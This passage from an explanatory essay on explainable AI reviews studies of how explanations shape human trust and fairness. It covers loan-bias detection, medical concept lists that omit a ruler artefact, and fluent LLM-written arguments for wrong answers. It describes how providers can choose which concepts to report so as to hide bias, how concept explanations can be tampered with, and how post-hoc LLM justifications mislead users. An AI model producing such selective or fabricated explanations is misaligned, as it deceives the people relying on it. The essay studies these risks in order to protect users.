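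The participants apparently assumed that a model whose explanation leaves out race and gender doesn't use them. That assumption can be wrong even when the explanation is true. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants and, for others, the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. The explanation showed how much each displayed feature had contributed, which the researchers could read directly from the model's weights.

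Explanations made people more likely to notice the unfairness when gender was listed, but not when the bias came through the university. With both models, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's decisions. That seems plausible, and it means noticing a bias isn't enough to make people correct it.

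### Choosing which concepts to report

Some programs that generate counterfactuals also let the provider choose which features an explanation may mention, according to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023). If the provider leaves out gender, the explanations will never reveal discrimination by gender.

A list of concepts works in much the same way. In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture a melanoma score of 3.0. An irregular border contributes 1.0, uneven colour 0.5 and a ruler beside the mole 1.5. The developer tests only concepts from the dermatologists' checklist and reports the 1.0 and the 0.5. Both numbers are correct, but if the developer converts them to percentages of the reported total, the border gets 67% and colour 33%. A doctor could easily mistake these for shares of the whole score, which are actually 33% and 17%.

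A completeness test might reveal that the listed concepts don't account for half the score. But if doctors usually put a ruler next to large moles, "large diameter" could act as a proxy for the ruler, as other facts did for race in the bail study. The list would then look nearly complete even though it omits the model's reliance on the ruler.

We are inferring that a respectable list of medical concepts would win as much trust as the misleading bail explanations did. Lakkaraju and Bastani used rules about input features rather than concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that medical concepts failed to expose a hospital tag, but their study had no participants. A direct test would show doctors the same classifier with two true lists of concepts, only one of which includes the ruler, and ask whether they would use the classifier. Doctors might be harder to mislead than the law students were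 if they know that rulers are a common problem.

A bad list can also be unintentional. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that the choice of concepts for a bottleneck model reflects cultural and social assumptions that may disadvantage some groups. For TCAV, example pictures taken mostly from the majority population may produce a concept direction that is less meaningful for minority patients. The review also warns that protected attributes such as gender can leak into a bottleneck model's predictions, so the model may use them even when they aren't on the list. Researchers have also altered concept explanations by tampering with the inputs to the analysis, including the example pictures that define a concept, as in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

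### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

Two 2026 experiments examined explanations that language models wrote for answers that were often wrong. Neither tested concept-based explanations, but both are relevant to any explanation given to users in confident prose, such as a description of a model's activations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem, and they earned a 25-cent bonus each time they judged an answer correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of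 that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
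| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, so every kind of explanation reduced it. People who saw the written reasoning accepted right answers 21.0 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20.8 points for people who saw arguments for and against. Overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that one-sided explanations increase false trust and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

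The groups differed more in which mistakes they made. People accepted wrong answers most often when they saw only the argument for the answer, and least often when they saw both sides. This favours showing both sides when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 11-point difference between these two presentations could still be chance, and the 4-point difference between the one-sided argument and no explanation certainly could be.

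The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. In 83% of cases, participants said that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. Yet a different language model wrote that argument afterwards and was given only the problem and the answer, so the argument couldn't have been based on how the first model reached its answer.

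Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied the style of explanations. They had a language model write explanations with different kinds of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong.

For about 65% of the answers, participants said they based their trust rating on the explanation. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, not a statistically significant difference. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

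Fan and colleagues take the first pair of numbers as a sign that persuasive explanations hide errors. But participants reported their own reasons, and anyone who spotted an error would probably have cited their own knowledge. That would leave the cases in which nobody noticed an error, where similar ratings for right and wrong answers are to be expected. Across all the reasons people gave, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The study also had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations created.

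The comparisons between subjects and between styles are more useful. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 versus 4.98), while on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76 in biology and medicine, compared with 3.95 and 4.98 in mathematics and logic. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. A ranking of particular combinations deserves less weight, because there were 126 possible combinations, with only about 65 ratings each on average.

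Participants only rated their trust, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have acted on a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues propose, but didn't test, checking every citation and number automatically, marking those that can't be confirmed, and adding stronger warnings on difficult topics.

### Protections for users

An independent audit is the most obvious protection against a false or selective explanation, provided the auditor can run the model and choose which concepts to test. An auditor who saw only the third bail explanation and its 98% agreement would have little reason to object. Lakkaraju and Bastani came close to testing such an audit. They let the remaining six students explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

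That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that users would find faults nobody suspects. The students had already named race and gender as unacceptable, so they knew what to ask about. The experiment also let users investigate for themselves, whereas most users would have to rely on somebody else's report. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals that would make developers tell regulators in advance about the risks of their explanations, so that users don't have to do all the checking themselves.

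Providers could also usefully disclose every concept they tested, including those they left out of the explanation, and how much of the output the reported concepts fail to explain. The closest evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, who disclosed a bias instead of a concept list. After participants had judged ten loan applicants, the researchers told them that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some participants also learned which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

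Without explanations, telling people about the bias had no measurable effect. When the model used universities, adding the link to gender made more people call it unfair, but their decisions became no fairer. Only the combination of disclosure and explanations improved both awareness and decisions. With the model that used gender directly, participants who had explanations accepted more women after the disclosure, but the ratio of women to men accepted did not improve significantly. A survey between the two rounds asked whether the model was fair, which may have prompted some of the changes, though people without explanations answered the same question and their decisions didn't improve. This suggests that a concept list naming "university" isn't enough unless users also learn what the model can infer from it.

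Showing the case against an answer is the only one of these protections that also addresses persuasive explanations directly. Miller proposed a more radical version in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). Instead of recommending an answer and defending it, the system would help people examine the options and give evidence for and against each one on request. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this to concepts with a tool that shows positive and negative evidence for several diagnoses of a skin lesion. It uses the weight of evidence, which in its usual form is

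weight = ln(P(concept | diagnosis) / P(concept | other diagnoses))

If an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions (invented figures), its weight for melanoma is ln 4, or about 1.4. A concept less common in melanomas than in other lesions has a negative weight and counts against the diagnosis.

Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants used the evidence more often when shown both sides for every option than when shown a recommendation with an explanation. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions and little engagement with the evidence. Its participants saw the evidence only if they asked for it, whereas Palod and colleagues displayed both arguments automatically. That may explain part of the difference, and it is a reason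 to show the case against an answer by default.

Showing people the opposing case can also do harm. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew the solution judged 61.5% of the answers correctly when they saw both sides and 80.0% when they saw only the answer. These subgroups were small, but an argument against a correct answer could well make someone who had rightly accepted it doubt it. In one question from *From Evidence to Decision*, all the evidence supported "medium", and the evidence against "high" was strong. Every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

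Concept explanations have an advantage here because they can draw opposing evidence from the model's own computation instead of from a language model told to argue. For the ox, an explanation could show that the spots raised the dalmatian score and the horns lowered it, but only if the network responded to horns and somebody had included horns in the list of concepts.
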